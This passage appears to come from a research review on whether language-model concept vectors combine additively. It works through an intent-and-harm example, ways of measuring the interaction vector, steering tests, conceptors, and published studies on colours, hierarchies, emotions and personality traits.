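Guo and colleagues also ran the test on a BERT model before any training. The cosine was 0.988 with both real and shuffled labels, so it gave no information about concepts. But the correct combination was in the top five 44% of the time, almost as often as after two million training steps (48%). Guo and colleagues don't explain this figure, but a likely cause is that requests with the same labels share words such as "movie", which give them similar vectors even in an untrained network. It would therefore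 be wise to run the intent-to-harm test on an untrained copy of the model too, because a match there can't come from anything the model has learned about malice.

To test a composed vector for intent to harm, researchers could combine ten ways of acting, such as deliberately, by accident or under orders, with ten outcomes, such as injury, theft or rescue, and extract a direct vector for each of the 100 combinations. They would then rank these vectors by their cosine similarity to the sum of the vectors for "deliberately" and "injury". The most informative comparisons are with the 18 combinations that share one component with deliberate injury, such as deliberate rescue and injury under orders. If the sum mostly represents harm, injury under orders will score about as high as deliberate injury.

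Beating shuffled labels is a much weaker result. Lee and colleagues point out that rejecting this kind of null hypothesis doesn't establish that the representation is linear. A sum could easily beat shuffled labels even if there were also a large interaction vector.

### Measuring the interaction without inflating it

The most direct measurement is the length of the interaction vector, m11 − m10 − m01 + m00. Noise makes this vector look long even when the true interaction is zero. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure the distance between two patterns of brain activity. *Representational models* explains that ordinary distances come out too large because the calculation squares the errors before adding them, so the errors can't cancel.

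The solution is to estimate the difference twice, from independent halves of the data, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so their products average to zero. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note that such estimates fall symmetrically around zero when there is no true difference, so some are negative.

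The interaction vector is a difference between two differences, so the same method applies.

1. **Split the storylines in half at random.** Each half needs all four versions of its storylines.
2. **Compute the interaction vector in each half.** Suppose that the true vector is (0, 0, 2), and the halves give (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 2).
3. **Take the dot product.** Here it is 1 − 1 + 4 = 4, which is the true squared length. Squaring either half's estimate would have given 6.
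4. **Do the same for the direct vector and divide.** With a squared length of 17 for the direct vector, the interaction's share is 4/17, or 24%.
5. **Repeat with many random splits and average the results.** This makes the answer depend less on one particular split.

The improvement is large in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 2,048 dimensions and 256 texts in each cell, if activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, an interaction that is truly zero would have an estimated squared length of about 32. The dot product of the estimates from the two halves would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 if the errors are independent and equally large in every dimension.

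Researchers can use the same figures to check whether they have enough stories. Suppose they want to know whether the interaction vector is less than a tenth as long as the direct vector. If the direct vector has a length of 30, a tenth is 3, and its square is 9, which is far above the noise. If the direct vector has a length of 5, a tenth is 0.5, and its square is only 0.25. Detecting that at two standard deviations would take about 2,900 stories per cell.

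Schütt and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. Researchers should draw whole storylines, because they want the conclusion to hold for new ones. They also have to split the data in half before drawing. Otherwise, copies of the same storyline could land in both halves, and the errors in the two halves would no longer be independent.

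A nonzero interaction may have an ordinary explanation, such as blame. In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, people's average permissibility ratings were 5.86 for no harm, 3.48 for accidental harm, 2.32 for attempted harm and 1.29 for successful harm. A harmful outcome therefore lowered the rating by 2.38 when the intention was neutral but by only 1.03 when it was bad, perhaps because ratings of attempted harm were already low. If a model represented permissibility along one direction and matched these ratings, its activations would have to contain an interaction along that direction. To test whether blame explains the interaction, researchers could extract a blame vector from unrelated texts and compare it with the interaction vector.

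### Detecting deliberate harm in new stories

A sum that misses part of the direct vector may still be a good detector. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that the difference in means was among the best methods they compared for detecting concepts in two Gemma models. They rescaled each vector to length one and took its dot product with the activations. Researchers can score the evaluation storylines this way with both the sum and the direct vector, and compare how well each detects the concept.

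A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Researchers should report it separately for deliberate harm against each of the other three cells. If 90% of the negative examples are harmless and 10% are accidental harms, the harm vector alone could reach a pooled AUROC of 0.95 without separating deliberate harms from accidental ones.

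Wu and colleagues also included hard negatives in the evaluation. These are texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For intent to harm, they could describe an accident in which someone had "deliberately" chosen the best tea, or a gift that comes in an old "poison" bottle.

Vectors that detect each component well do not necessarily detect the combination well. Stein and colleagues measured how strongly an image or sentence expressed each component, and trained a linear model to predict the combination from those scores. On pictures of coloured shapes, one extraction method produced vectors that detected the separate colours and shapes with an average AUROC of 0.907. Predicting the combinations from these vectors' scores gave an average precision of 0.780, compared with 1.000 for simple averages over labelled pictures and 0.568 for random vectors. On facts that varied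 in topic and truth, even the labelled averages reached only 0.625, compared with 0.461 for random vectors. This test shows whether the component scores contain enough information to detect the combination, but not whether the vectors add, because the linear model learned its weights from labelled combinations.

Bernardi et al. (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, describe a related test from neuroscience, in which a decoder is tested on conditions absent from its training. To apply it to concept vectors, researchers would train a harm probe on accidents and test it on deliberate acts. Under exact addition, the probe should separate harmful from harmless stories about equally well in both sets. Failure would count against addition, but success would be only weak evidence for it, because the probe would also succeed if deliberate harm had a separate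 malice axis.

### One threshold for two concepts

As in the monitor described earlier, a sum can detect cases that have both components, at least on average, if the threshold is high enough. If the sum is (2, 3, 0), its dot products with the average accidental kindness, planned gift, accidental poisoning and deliberate poisoning are 0, 4, 9 and 13, so a threshold of 11 separates deliberate poisoning from the rest.

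But individual stories vary in severity. If an accident is s times as harmful as the average one, it scores 9s, and a deliberate act of the same severity scores 4 + 9s. The monitor would therefore flag an accident only 23% worse than average but miss a deliberate act 23% milder than average. For example, it could flag an accidental gas explosion but miss someone deliberately hiding a colleague's medicine for an hour.

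The earlier monitor, which weights intent and harm equally, makes fewer of these errors. It flags an accident only if the accident is more than 1.5 times as harmful as average, and it misses a deliberate act only if the act is less than half as harmful as average.

If addition is exact, the direct vector equals the sum and makes the same mistakes, so a sum that confuses severe accidents with mild malice is not evidence against addition. If the direct vector made fewer of these mistakes than the sum, it would probably contain something specific to deliberate harm. For example, a direct vector of (2, 3, 2) with its own midway threshold would correctly classify accidents up to 44% worse than average.

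A better monitor might set separate thresholds for harm and intent and require both to be exceeded. An accident would then stay below the intent threshold no matter how severe it was. This works only if harm doesn't change the intent reading, which researchers can check by comparing the intent readings for accidental kindnesses and accidental poisonings.

The evaluation should include severe accidents, mild deliberate harms and failed attempts. If the harm reading reflects only what actually happened, the sum will miss the failed attempts, and a direct vector extracted from successful attempts may miss them too.

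### Steering with vectors of equal length

The last test is to add each vector to the model's activations and compare the effects. Researchers could give the model the start of a neutral story, such as "Mara stirred a spoonful into Tom's tea because", and judge whether the continuation describes an act that is deliberate, harmful or both.

The sum and the direct vector need the same length in this test, because a longer vector usually has a stronger effect. Researchers should add the components first, then rescale the sum. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a method that rescales each vector to length one before averaging them. This makes it easier to combine several traits with one shared strength, but it changes the direction of the sum whenever the components differ in length. Rescaling the sum hides any error in its length, so researchers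 should also run the test once without rescaling.

Researchers can choose the strength as Wu and colleagues did, by picking the best one on half of the prompts and measuring performance on the other half. In their test, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer full of malice but unreadable would score close to zero.

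Two vectors can also have similar average effects but different effects on individual prompts. Braun found that steering moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. So researchers should check whether the sum and the direct vector succeed and fail on the same prompts.

Researchers should also steer with the intent vector alone, the harm vector alone and a random vector, all scaled to the same length. Some prompts could include a second, unrelated act, such as a neighbour mowing the lawn. If the neighbour turns violent too, the vector has made the whole story more sinister instead of giving Mara an intent to harm Tom. Similarly, in the study of coloured shapes, a trial counted as a success only if a third object in the picture was unaffected.

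### What each result would mean

Before seeing any results, researchers should set a limit below which an interaction counts as negligible, for example a tenth of the direct vector's length. The table relies on such a limit.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The interaction is reliably below the limit, and both fitted weights are close to 1 | Addition holds, to within the limit, for this model, layer, token position and set of stories |
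| The fitted weights differ from 1, but the weighted sum matches the direct vector | Exact addition fails because one concept changes the strength of the other. A weighted sum may still be useful |
| The cosine is high, but harm alone does as well or better | This counts against addition if the intent vector is clear in harmless stories. Otherwise the intent vector may be too noisy |
| The cosine is high, but wrong pairs or an untrained model do as well | The match probably comes from shared wording or structure, so it isn't evidence of addition |
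| The cosine is low, and so is the noise ceiling | There are too few stories to tell |
| The cosine is low, and the negative examples are accidental harms | This says nothing against addition. The direct vector should be compared with the intent vector |
| The interaction is reliably above the limit, but the sum detects and steers as well as the direct vector | Addition fails as a description of the activations, but the sum is good enough for these uses |
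| The interaction is reliably above the limit, including in stories by new authors, and the direct vector detects or steers better | This is the strongest evidence against addition. The model represents something about deliberate harm that the sum lacks |
| The sum and the direct vector both confuse severe accidents with mild malice | Exact addition predicts this, so it doesn't count against it |

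## Do the vectors of high-level concepts add up when measured?

Researchers have measured the geometry of many high-level concepts, including colours and shapes, animals and mammals, and joy and fear. The results are often consistent with the concepts adding up, but most researchers inferred this from patterns such as perpendicular vectors instead of comparing a sum with a direct vector. The same patterns can appear when there is a large interaction, and some appear even in random vectors.

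### Coloured shapes, birds and true statements

In 2024, Stein and colleagues asked whether a model's vectors for known concepts combine, and whether common extraction methods find vectors that do. They used three small labelled datasets. The first had images of single objects in three colours and three shapes, and the second had photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, so each had nine combinations. The third had true and false statements about three topics, which made six combinations. They ran the images through CLIP and the statements through Llama-2 13B Chat. They then averaged the model's representations of all red objects to get the vector for "red", those of all red spheres to get the vector for "red sphere", and so on.

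They then compared these labelled averages with vectors from methods that don't use labels. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, while k-means sorts the data into clusters and uses their centres. The table gives the average precision for the test described in the previous section, in which a linear model predicts each combination from the scores for its two components.

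| Vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| k-means | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Stein and colleagues' method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The vectors of known concepts combined best, and those from standard methods usually combined less well. PCA was almost perfect on the coloured shapes but hardly better than random vectors on the facts. One weakness of PCA is that it makes all its vectors perpendicular to each other, even though the labelled averages were roughly perpendicular only for concepts from different attributes, such as red and sphere, and not for concepts from the same attribute, such as red and blue.

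Stein and colleagues based their method, Compositional Concept Extraction, on this pattern. It searches for a subspace in which the data form distinct clusters and takes the cluster centres as the concepts of one attribute. It then removes that subspace from the data and repeats the search for the next attribute. On the coloured shapes, the resulting vectors had an average cosine of 0.992 with the labelled averages, compared with 0.745 for the best alternative. The cosines were lower for birds (0.770) and facts (0.804), and some older methods predicted the combinations there at least as well.

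Stein and colleagues also added some of these vectors. Pictures of white birds in hands had the highest dot products with the sum of the vectors for "white birds" and "birds in hands". This is only weak evidence of addition, because an image's dot product with a sum is the sum of its dot products with the two vectors. An image that scores high on both will rank near the top, whether or not the sum resembles the vector extracted directly for "white birds in hands".

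Another test measured how closely a weighted sum of concept vectors could match each individual example. Using the labelled averages as concept vectors, rather than random vectors, reduced the error by 36% on the coloured shapes but by only 14% on the facts. A sentence's vector represents much more than its topic and truth, so the remaining error isn't evidence against addition.

### Why averages make addition look better

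These tests are all indirect. Computing the cosine between the sum and the direct vector from the same averages would also be misleading, because the average for "red" includes the red spheres. Even if the model represented the nine combinations by unrelated random vectors, so that red spheres had nothing in common with red cubes, the sum of the red and sphere averages would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the red-sphere average after subtracting the overall mean.

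This is a milder version of the problem with ideal words in the two-by-two grid, where the agreement was perfect by construction. Researchers can avoid it by leaving the red spheres out of the overall mean and the averages for "red" and "sphere". The expected cosine for random vectors then falls to zero. Guo and colleagues left out combinations in this way, which makes their study a better test of addition.

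The right angles between colours and shapes are not strong evidence either. Stein and colleagues prove that different attributes should be nearly perpendicular, but their proof assumes that the vector for each combination is drawn independently at random. In a three-by-three grid of such vectors, interaction accounts for half of the variation between combinations. If the colours are equally common, their average vectors can't all be perpendicular after centring, because they sum to zero.

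Parallelograms are better evidence, since a parallelogram has an interaction vector of zero. Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for them in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), among the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. They report "crystals" whose faces are parallelograms or trapezoids. Only the parallelograms fit exact addition, because the parallel sides of a trapezoid differ in length, as in the earlier example where harm moved the activations three times as far in deliberate acts as in accidents.

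### Is a mammal an animal plus something else?

Deliberate harm is a kind of harm, just as a mammal is a kind of animal, so research on hierarchies may be relevant to the question. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended their earlier theory of concepts like gender to categories like animals. They looked for a vector whose dot product is the same positive number with every animal word and zero with every other word. Adding this vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds.

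They prove that if such vectors exist, a narrower category's vector is the broader one's plus a perpendicular difference:

mammal vector = animal vector + (mammal vector − animal vector).

The equation holds for any two vectors, so the right angle is the only testable claim. To test addition, researchers would have to extract the difference separately. They can't do this for mammals, because one cell of the two-by-two grid would have to contain mammals that are not animals.

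Intent and harm do fill all four cells, but a right angle wouldn't show that their vectors add. In the worked example, subtracting the harm vector, (0, 3, 0), from the direct vector, (2, 3, 2), leaves (2, 0, 2). This difference is perpendicular to the harm vector, as the theory predicts, but it is the sum of the intent vector, (2, 0, 0), and an interaction vector of the same length, (0, 0, 2). Addition can also hold without a right angle. If the intent vector were (2, 1, 0) and addition were exact, the direct vector would be (2, 4, 0), and its difference from the harm vector would not be perpendicular to the harm vector.

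Park and colleagues tested their theory on the output vectors of words in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and kept 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories for Gemma. After whitening the vectors, they estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words in the category averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0.

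As predicted, adding a vector that points from plants to animals in Gemma raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and barely changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words, with an average change of −0.06. Individual words followed the prediction only roughly. The standard deviation across the reptile and mammal pairs was 1.2, so the odds of a particular reptile against a particular mammal could easily change by a factor of three in either direction.

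### Would random categories pass the same test?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension. They repeated the analysis with emotion words, categories of random objects such as "toaster, penguin, jelly", and random numbers in place of the trained output vectors. All three gave much the same results as the animals. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the sadness vector, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine.

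The argument is easiest to follow in a model with as many dimensions as words. Whitening can then make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, so any invented hierarchy passes the test. With six words, the whitened vectors could be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. An invented category might contain the first three words, and a narrower one only the first.

- The broader category's vector is the average of its words, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0).
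- The narrower category's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).
- Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to the broader category's vector.

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its word vectors perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues argue that the result should still hold approximately, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

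The 2025 conference version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that partly answer this objection. In one, they replaced the broader category with a random one, and the right angle disappeared. This control is weak because the right angle would also disappear if all unrelated categories were perpendicular. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between a − b and b is −0.71, rather than the 0 of a right angle.

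A better control shuffles the output vectors among the words. When Park and colleagues used every word in each category, the shuffled vectors also produced right angles, because the list of mammals is part of the list of animals. This result supports the critics. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the narrower list no longer fell entirely within the broader one. The real vectors stayed nearly perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2. So words in a real category share something that also holds for words outside the sample. Categories of random objects would probably fail this version of the test.

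Related concepts may share only a tendency for their words to appear together in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words co-occur less often the further apart they are in WordNet, and fitted an exponential curve to the decline. Vectors built from this curve alone showed nearly the same right angles as Gemma's.

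The curve also predicts that the main axes of variation separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart sampled many 15-word trees, used shuffled labels as a baseline, and confirmed this in both word2vec and Gemma 2B. They report similar conclusions with and without whitening, so whitening can't fully explain the hierarchical structure. But the model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce this structure.

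All of this evidence concerns single words at the last layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models and included names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". For each domain and level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map (a matrix plus a constant vector) that takes, for example, "Osaka" to "Japan". They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting.

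In Llama 3.1 8B, concept vectors derived from these maps identified the correct parent 52% to 93% of the time, depending on the domain. Simple averages over a parent's members did so only 29% to 47% of the time. A linear map can therefore recover the hierarchy, but this doesn't show that adding one fixed vector would work, because a matrix can move each city by a different vector. Sakata and colleagues also kept only relations that the models already answered correctly, which makes the test easier.

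### Red squares and blue triangles

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* has vectors for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. The steering test described earlier used averages and linear probes, and the researchers also tried probe vectors restricted to ten dimensions. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

| Extraction method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
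|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Linear probes, restricted to ten dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

The averages' success at steering doesn't show that colours and shapes add, because an average over pictures of red squares includes any interaction between "red" and "square".

The restricted probes come closer to a test of addition. If colours and shapes add exactly, all the differences among the 36 vectors fit into ten dimensions, five for colours and five for shapes. Keeping only the ten dimensions with the most variance improved steering in every model, which is consistent with exact addition. However, those ten dimensions could still contain some interaction between colour and shape, and removing noise from the probes might have improved steering even if addition were false.

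The cosines among the 36 vectors are also consistent with addition, but the same pattern could also come from a sizeable interaction. Pairs that share a colour or a shape are more similar than pairs that share neither, and it makes little difference which colour or shape they share. Suppose each vector is the sum of a colour part, a shape part and a part unique to the combination, all equally long and perpendicular. Pairs that share one feature then have a cosine of 1/3 and the rest have a cosine of zero, so the groups separate cleanly even though the interaction accounts for a third of each vector's squared length.

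The researchers also extracted vectors for the colours alone, from pictures of simple shapes, and tested them on 60 photographs of real objects. These averaged vectors made the models report the intended new colour 85% to 96% of the time. This is consistent with exact addition, but a trial counted as a success whenever the model named the right colour, so the displacement could vary considerably between objects without affecting the score.

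The 36 averages would allow a proper test without any new pictures, as long as the researchers used them before rescaling them to length one. Under exact addition,

red circle + blue square − blue circle = red square.

They could average such predictions over all the other colours and shapes and compare the result with the actual vector for "red square". The prediction would not use that vector, so the comparison would avoid the problem with labelled averages.

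Combinations that share a feature are also easier to confuse. When the researchers asked whether a crowded picture contained a target such as a purple heart, accuracy fell as the most similar other object became more like the target. Across groups of trials where the target was present, this similarity correlated with accuracy at −0.90 to −0.97. A composed vector for deliberate harm would overlap with one for accidental harm in the same way, because both include the harm vector.

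### Emotions and attitudes

Emotions might suit a test of addition because people describe some of them as blends, such as nostalgia, which is partly happy and partly sad. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding these vectors shifted the model's choices in forced-choice tests.

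*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the extraction in an open model. The cosine was 0.987 between the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" and 0.977 between those for "joyful" and "happy". *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) describes another set of emotion vectors. Each was made by averaging activations over stories, removing the overall mean and variation also found in neutral text, and rescaling to length one. In this set, "optimistic" and "upset" had a cosine of −0.83, and two axes accounted for 57% of the variation among the vectors.

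These numbers compare single emotions with each other, so we can use them to identify blends that would make poor tests, but not to tell whether a blend's vector is the sum of its component emotions' vectors.

- **Near-synonyms.** The sum of "afraid" and "scared" has a cosine of 0.997 with each of them. If it matched a direct vector, either word alone would match it about as well.
- **Opposites.** If two vectors of length one have a cosine of −0.83, their sum has a length of only 0.58. Most of each vector cancels, so errors in the estimates have a larger effect on the sum's direction.

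Testing whether the vectors add up would require a demanding baseline even for unrelated emotions. Two axes account for 57% of the variation, so a typical cosine between two of these vectors has an absolute value of at least about 0.4. The sum of the vectors for joy and surprise could be close to the vector for delight only because many pleasant emotions lie in the same region.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) says that emotion vectors built from sparse-autoencoder features can express blends of emotions. But a text that mixes two emotions can activate the features for each and also others that appear only when the emotions are mixed. To check for these additional features, researchers could write stories in which a character feels fear, pride, both or neither, and measure the interaction vector in the same way as for intent and harm.

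Researchers would also need a realistic upper limit for the cosine. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) compares the average activations for the same emotion in synthetic and human-written texts, and reports high cosines in several Llama, OLMo and Ministral models. The same comparison could provide that limit if researchers first subtract what the activations for all the texts have in common.

Some attitudes overlap too much for a single cosine to describe, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues represented each concept by many directions. They then measured the overlap between two concepts' ten strongest directions, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular sets) to 1 (identical sets). Across three Gemma and Qwen models, the overlap was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, 0.34 for sentiment and depression, and 0.50 for attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights. These figures may partly reflect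 what all activations have in common, since sharing just one direction out of ten gives an overlap of 0.1.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues combine two concepts mainly by keeping the directions that both share, and they find that this works better for related concepts than for distant ones. Addition differs because it can also combine concepts that share no direction. If intent is (2, 0, 0) and harm is (0, 3, 0), their sum, (2, 3, 0), contains both, but keeping only shared directions would leave nothing to represent intent to harm.

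## Does adding two concept vectors change behaviour as the joint concept would?

Adding an intent vector and a harm vector to a model's activations could produce text about intent to harm, or text in which intent and harm appear separately. In the second case, the model might write that Mara deliberately brewed Tom's favourite tea and then scalded him by accident.

Most researchers who add concept vectors test only whether both traits appear in the output, and both traits often do. In the closest published comparison, the combined vector did worse than a directly extracted one on at least two of three tasks, but the way the researchers combined the vectors probably explains part of the difference.

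For some pairs of concepts, the distinction between the summed vectors and the joint concept hardly matters. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* combines vectors for the language of an answer with vectors for traits such as conciseness, in several model families. A concise answer in French is an answer that is both concise and in French, so a directly extracted vector would have little to represent beyond those two components. Success with such a pair is weak evidence that addition works for intent to harm, because that concept requires the intent to be directed at the harm.

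### Two tasks at once

The closest comparison comes from Postmus and Abreu (2024), whose method Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues later extended. They worked with functions, such as turning a word into its opposite, instead of concepts like harm. To get a vector for opposites, they gave GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters) 100 prompts, each listing nine pairs such as "awake: asleep" and ending with a new word and a colon. The function's vector is the average activation at that final colon. Adding this vector while the model reads "simple:" with no examples should make the model continue with "complex".

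They then built three compound tasks from pairs of functions. One was to translate an English word into French and give its opposite, which would turn "good" into "mauvais". For each task, they extracted a vector directly from examples of the task and compared it with the average of the two functions' vectors. The directly extracted vector was more accurate on at least two of the three tasks.

This apparent evidence against addition comes from an unfair comparison. Each function's vector is a plain average of activations, not a difference in means, so it includes a large part common to all activations. Let μ be this common part, and a and b the parts specific to the two functions. Under exact addition, the direct vector would be μ + a + b. The average of the two functions' vectors is μ + (a + b)/2, which includes only half of a and half of b.

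If μ is (10, 0, 0), a is (0, 2, 0) and b is (0, 0, 3), the average is (10, 1, 1.5) and the direct vector is (10, 2, 3). Their cosine is 0.99, but no steering strength can turn one into the other. Doubling the average gives (20, 2, 3), which has the right amount of each function but twice the common part.

The common part affects steering. When Postmus and Abreu subtracted a general average activation from the vector for naming a country's capital, accuracy on that task rose from 32% to 64%.

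Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, combined vectors in a way that avoids this problem. To make a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list", they computed

capital of first country + copy last item − copy first item.

The common part is added twice and subtracted once, so the result contains it once, as the direct vector does. This is the parallelogram from the two-by-two grid, with one choice between first and last and another between copying and naming the capital. Todd and colleagues found that composed vectors of this kind worked for some functions and sometimes did better than the direct vectors. The composed vectors failed for other functions, including some that the model could perform well from examples.

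### Conceptors

Postmus and Abreu were mainly interested in conceptors, which Herbert Jaeger had introduced to control an older kind of neural network. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations is large and shrinks the rest. Steering with a conceptor means multiplying the model's activation by this matrix instead of adding a vector to it.

The matrix C comes from a trade-off. Multiplying the activations x by C should change them as little as possible, but a penalty keeps the entries of C small. The solution is

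C = R (R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where R is the average of xxᵀ over the activations, I is the identity matrix, and α is a setting called the aperture. Along each main direction of the activations, C multiplies by σ / (σ + α⁻²), where σ is the average squared size of the activations in that direction. With α = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its value, and a direction with σ = 1/9 keeps 10%.

Conceptors steered GPT-J toward single functions much better than vectors did. The table gives the best accuracy across layers and settings. "Centred" means the researchers subtracted the general average activation first.

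| Function | Vector | Vector, centred | Conceptor | Conceptor, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 21% | 31% | 52% | 53% |
| Capitalising a word | 93% | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 64% | 82% | 85% |
| English to French | 19% | 34% | 59% | 61% |
| Present to past tense | 70% | 83% | 92% | 92% |

Another reason not to read much into the poor results for averaged vectors is that the vector for opposites worked only 21% of the time and the one for translation only 19%. If the two steps succeeded independently, the model would complete both only about 4% of the time, even if adding the vectors caused no further problems.

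Operations named after logical AND and OR can combine two conceptors. When both matrices have the same main directions, these operations reduce to arithmetic on the shares p and q that the two conceptors keep along each direction. AND keeps 1 / (1/p + 1/q − 1). OR converts each share to odds, p / (1 − p), adds the odds, and converts the sum back to a share. The next table applies these formulas to two perpendicular concepts, a direction that both conceptors keep, and a direction that neither keeps.

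| Direction | First conceptor | Second conceptor | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| First concept | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Second concept | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

When two concepts are perpendicular, AND removes most of what is specific to either one. OR keeps both, so it is closer to adding the two vectors. Neither Postmus and Abreu nor Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested OR for combining concepts.

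In GPT-J, AND was more accurate than averaging the two vectors, and for opposites in French it was also more accurate than the direct vector. This is surprising if AND discards most of what distinguishes the two functions. In the table, though, AND keeps about twice as much of each concept as of the unrelated direction. A higher steering strength could amplify that small difference, which may explain the accuracy.

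The success doesn't show that AND represents the compound task correctly, because conceptors did better than vectors in general. A conceptor extracted directly from the compound examples also beat the direct vector on all three tasks, and AND is more fairly compared with that conceptor.

### Political leaning, sentiment and abortion

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues applied AND to attitudes in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model. For each pair of concepts, they wrote 300 multiple-choice questions, such as what the federal government's top priority should be. One answer fitted both concepts, one fitted only the first, one only the second, and one was neutral. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

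Political leaning and sentiment have an overlap of only 0.19, as reported earlier, so AND should leave little to steer with. It should leave more for attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights, which have an overlap of 0.50.

The probabilities don't clearly follow this pattern. AND raised the probability of the answer that fitted both concepts from 0.26 to 0.32 for political leaning and sentiment, and slightly less, from 0.29 to 0.34, for abortion and LGBTQ rights. The main sign of weakness for the distant pair is that the model didn't choose the "both" answer more often, even though that answer's probability rose. The probability gains come from each method's best settings, so some of them may be due to selection.

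Combining AND with NOT, which suppresses a concept, had a clearer effect. Steering toward the concept of abortion while suppressing the concept of LGBTQ rights raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22.

The experiment didn't include a sum of two vectors or a conceptor extracted from examples of both concepts together. We therefore can't tell whether AND is better than addition, or whether either would change behaviour as the joint concept would.

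Intent to harm would also need a different kind of conceptor from those of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, who train each one on both ends of a scale. Their sentiment conceptor, for example, represents both positive and negative feeling. A conceptor trained on deliberate and accidental acts would likewise represent whether an act was deliberate, without favouring either. Combining it with a similar conceptor for harm could make a story focus on blame and injury without making any character malicious. Postmus and Abreu's method would suit this case better, because they trained each conceptor only on examples of its function.

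### Adding and subtracting personality traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, measured the effect of adding two vectors in more detail, using personality traits. They extracted vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two for each dimension of the Big Five, a standard model of personality. For each trait, they had the model answer questions while instructed to either show or avoid the trait, then took the difference in mean activations. Another language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed a trait.

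In their most informative test, they added the "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength of 1 and varied the strength of the "compassionate" vector. A strength of −1 means subtracting the vector. The table shows the results at layer 20 alongside the scores for the compassionate vector alone.

| Strength of compassionate vector | Compassion, without outgoing vector | Compassion, with outgoing vector | Outgoingness, with outgoing vector |
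|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 86.1 |

The outgoing vector alone raised the outgoingness score from 45.4 to 85.0. Changing the amount of the compassion vector then moved that score by no more than 1.1 points. Feng and colleagues found similar results in the four neighbouring layers and concluded that the two vectors are causally independent.

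The scores support this for addition. The compassionate vector at strength 1 raised compassion by 5.1 points alone and by 5.2 points together with the outgoing vector. But the unsteered model already scored 90.8 for compassion, so the outgoing vector alone was enough to make the model both outgoing and compassionate, and adding the compassionate vector could improve little on that.

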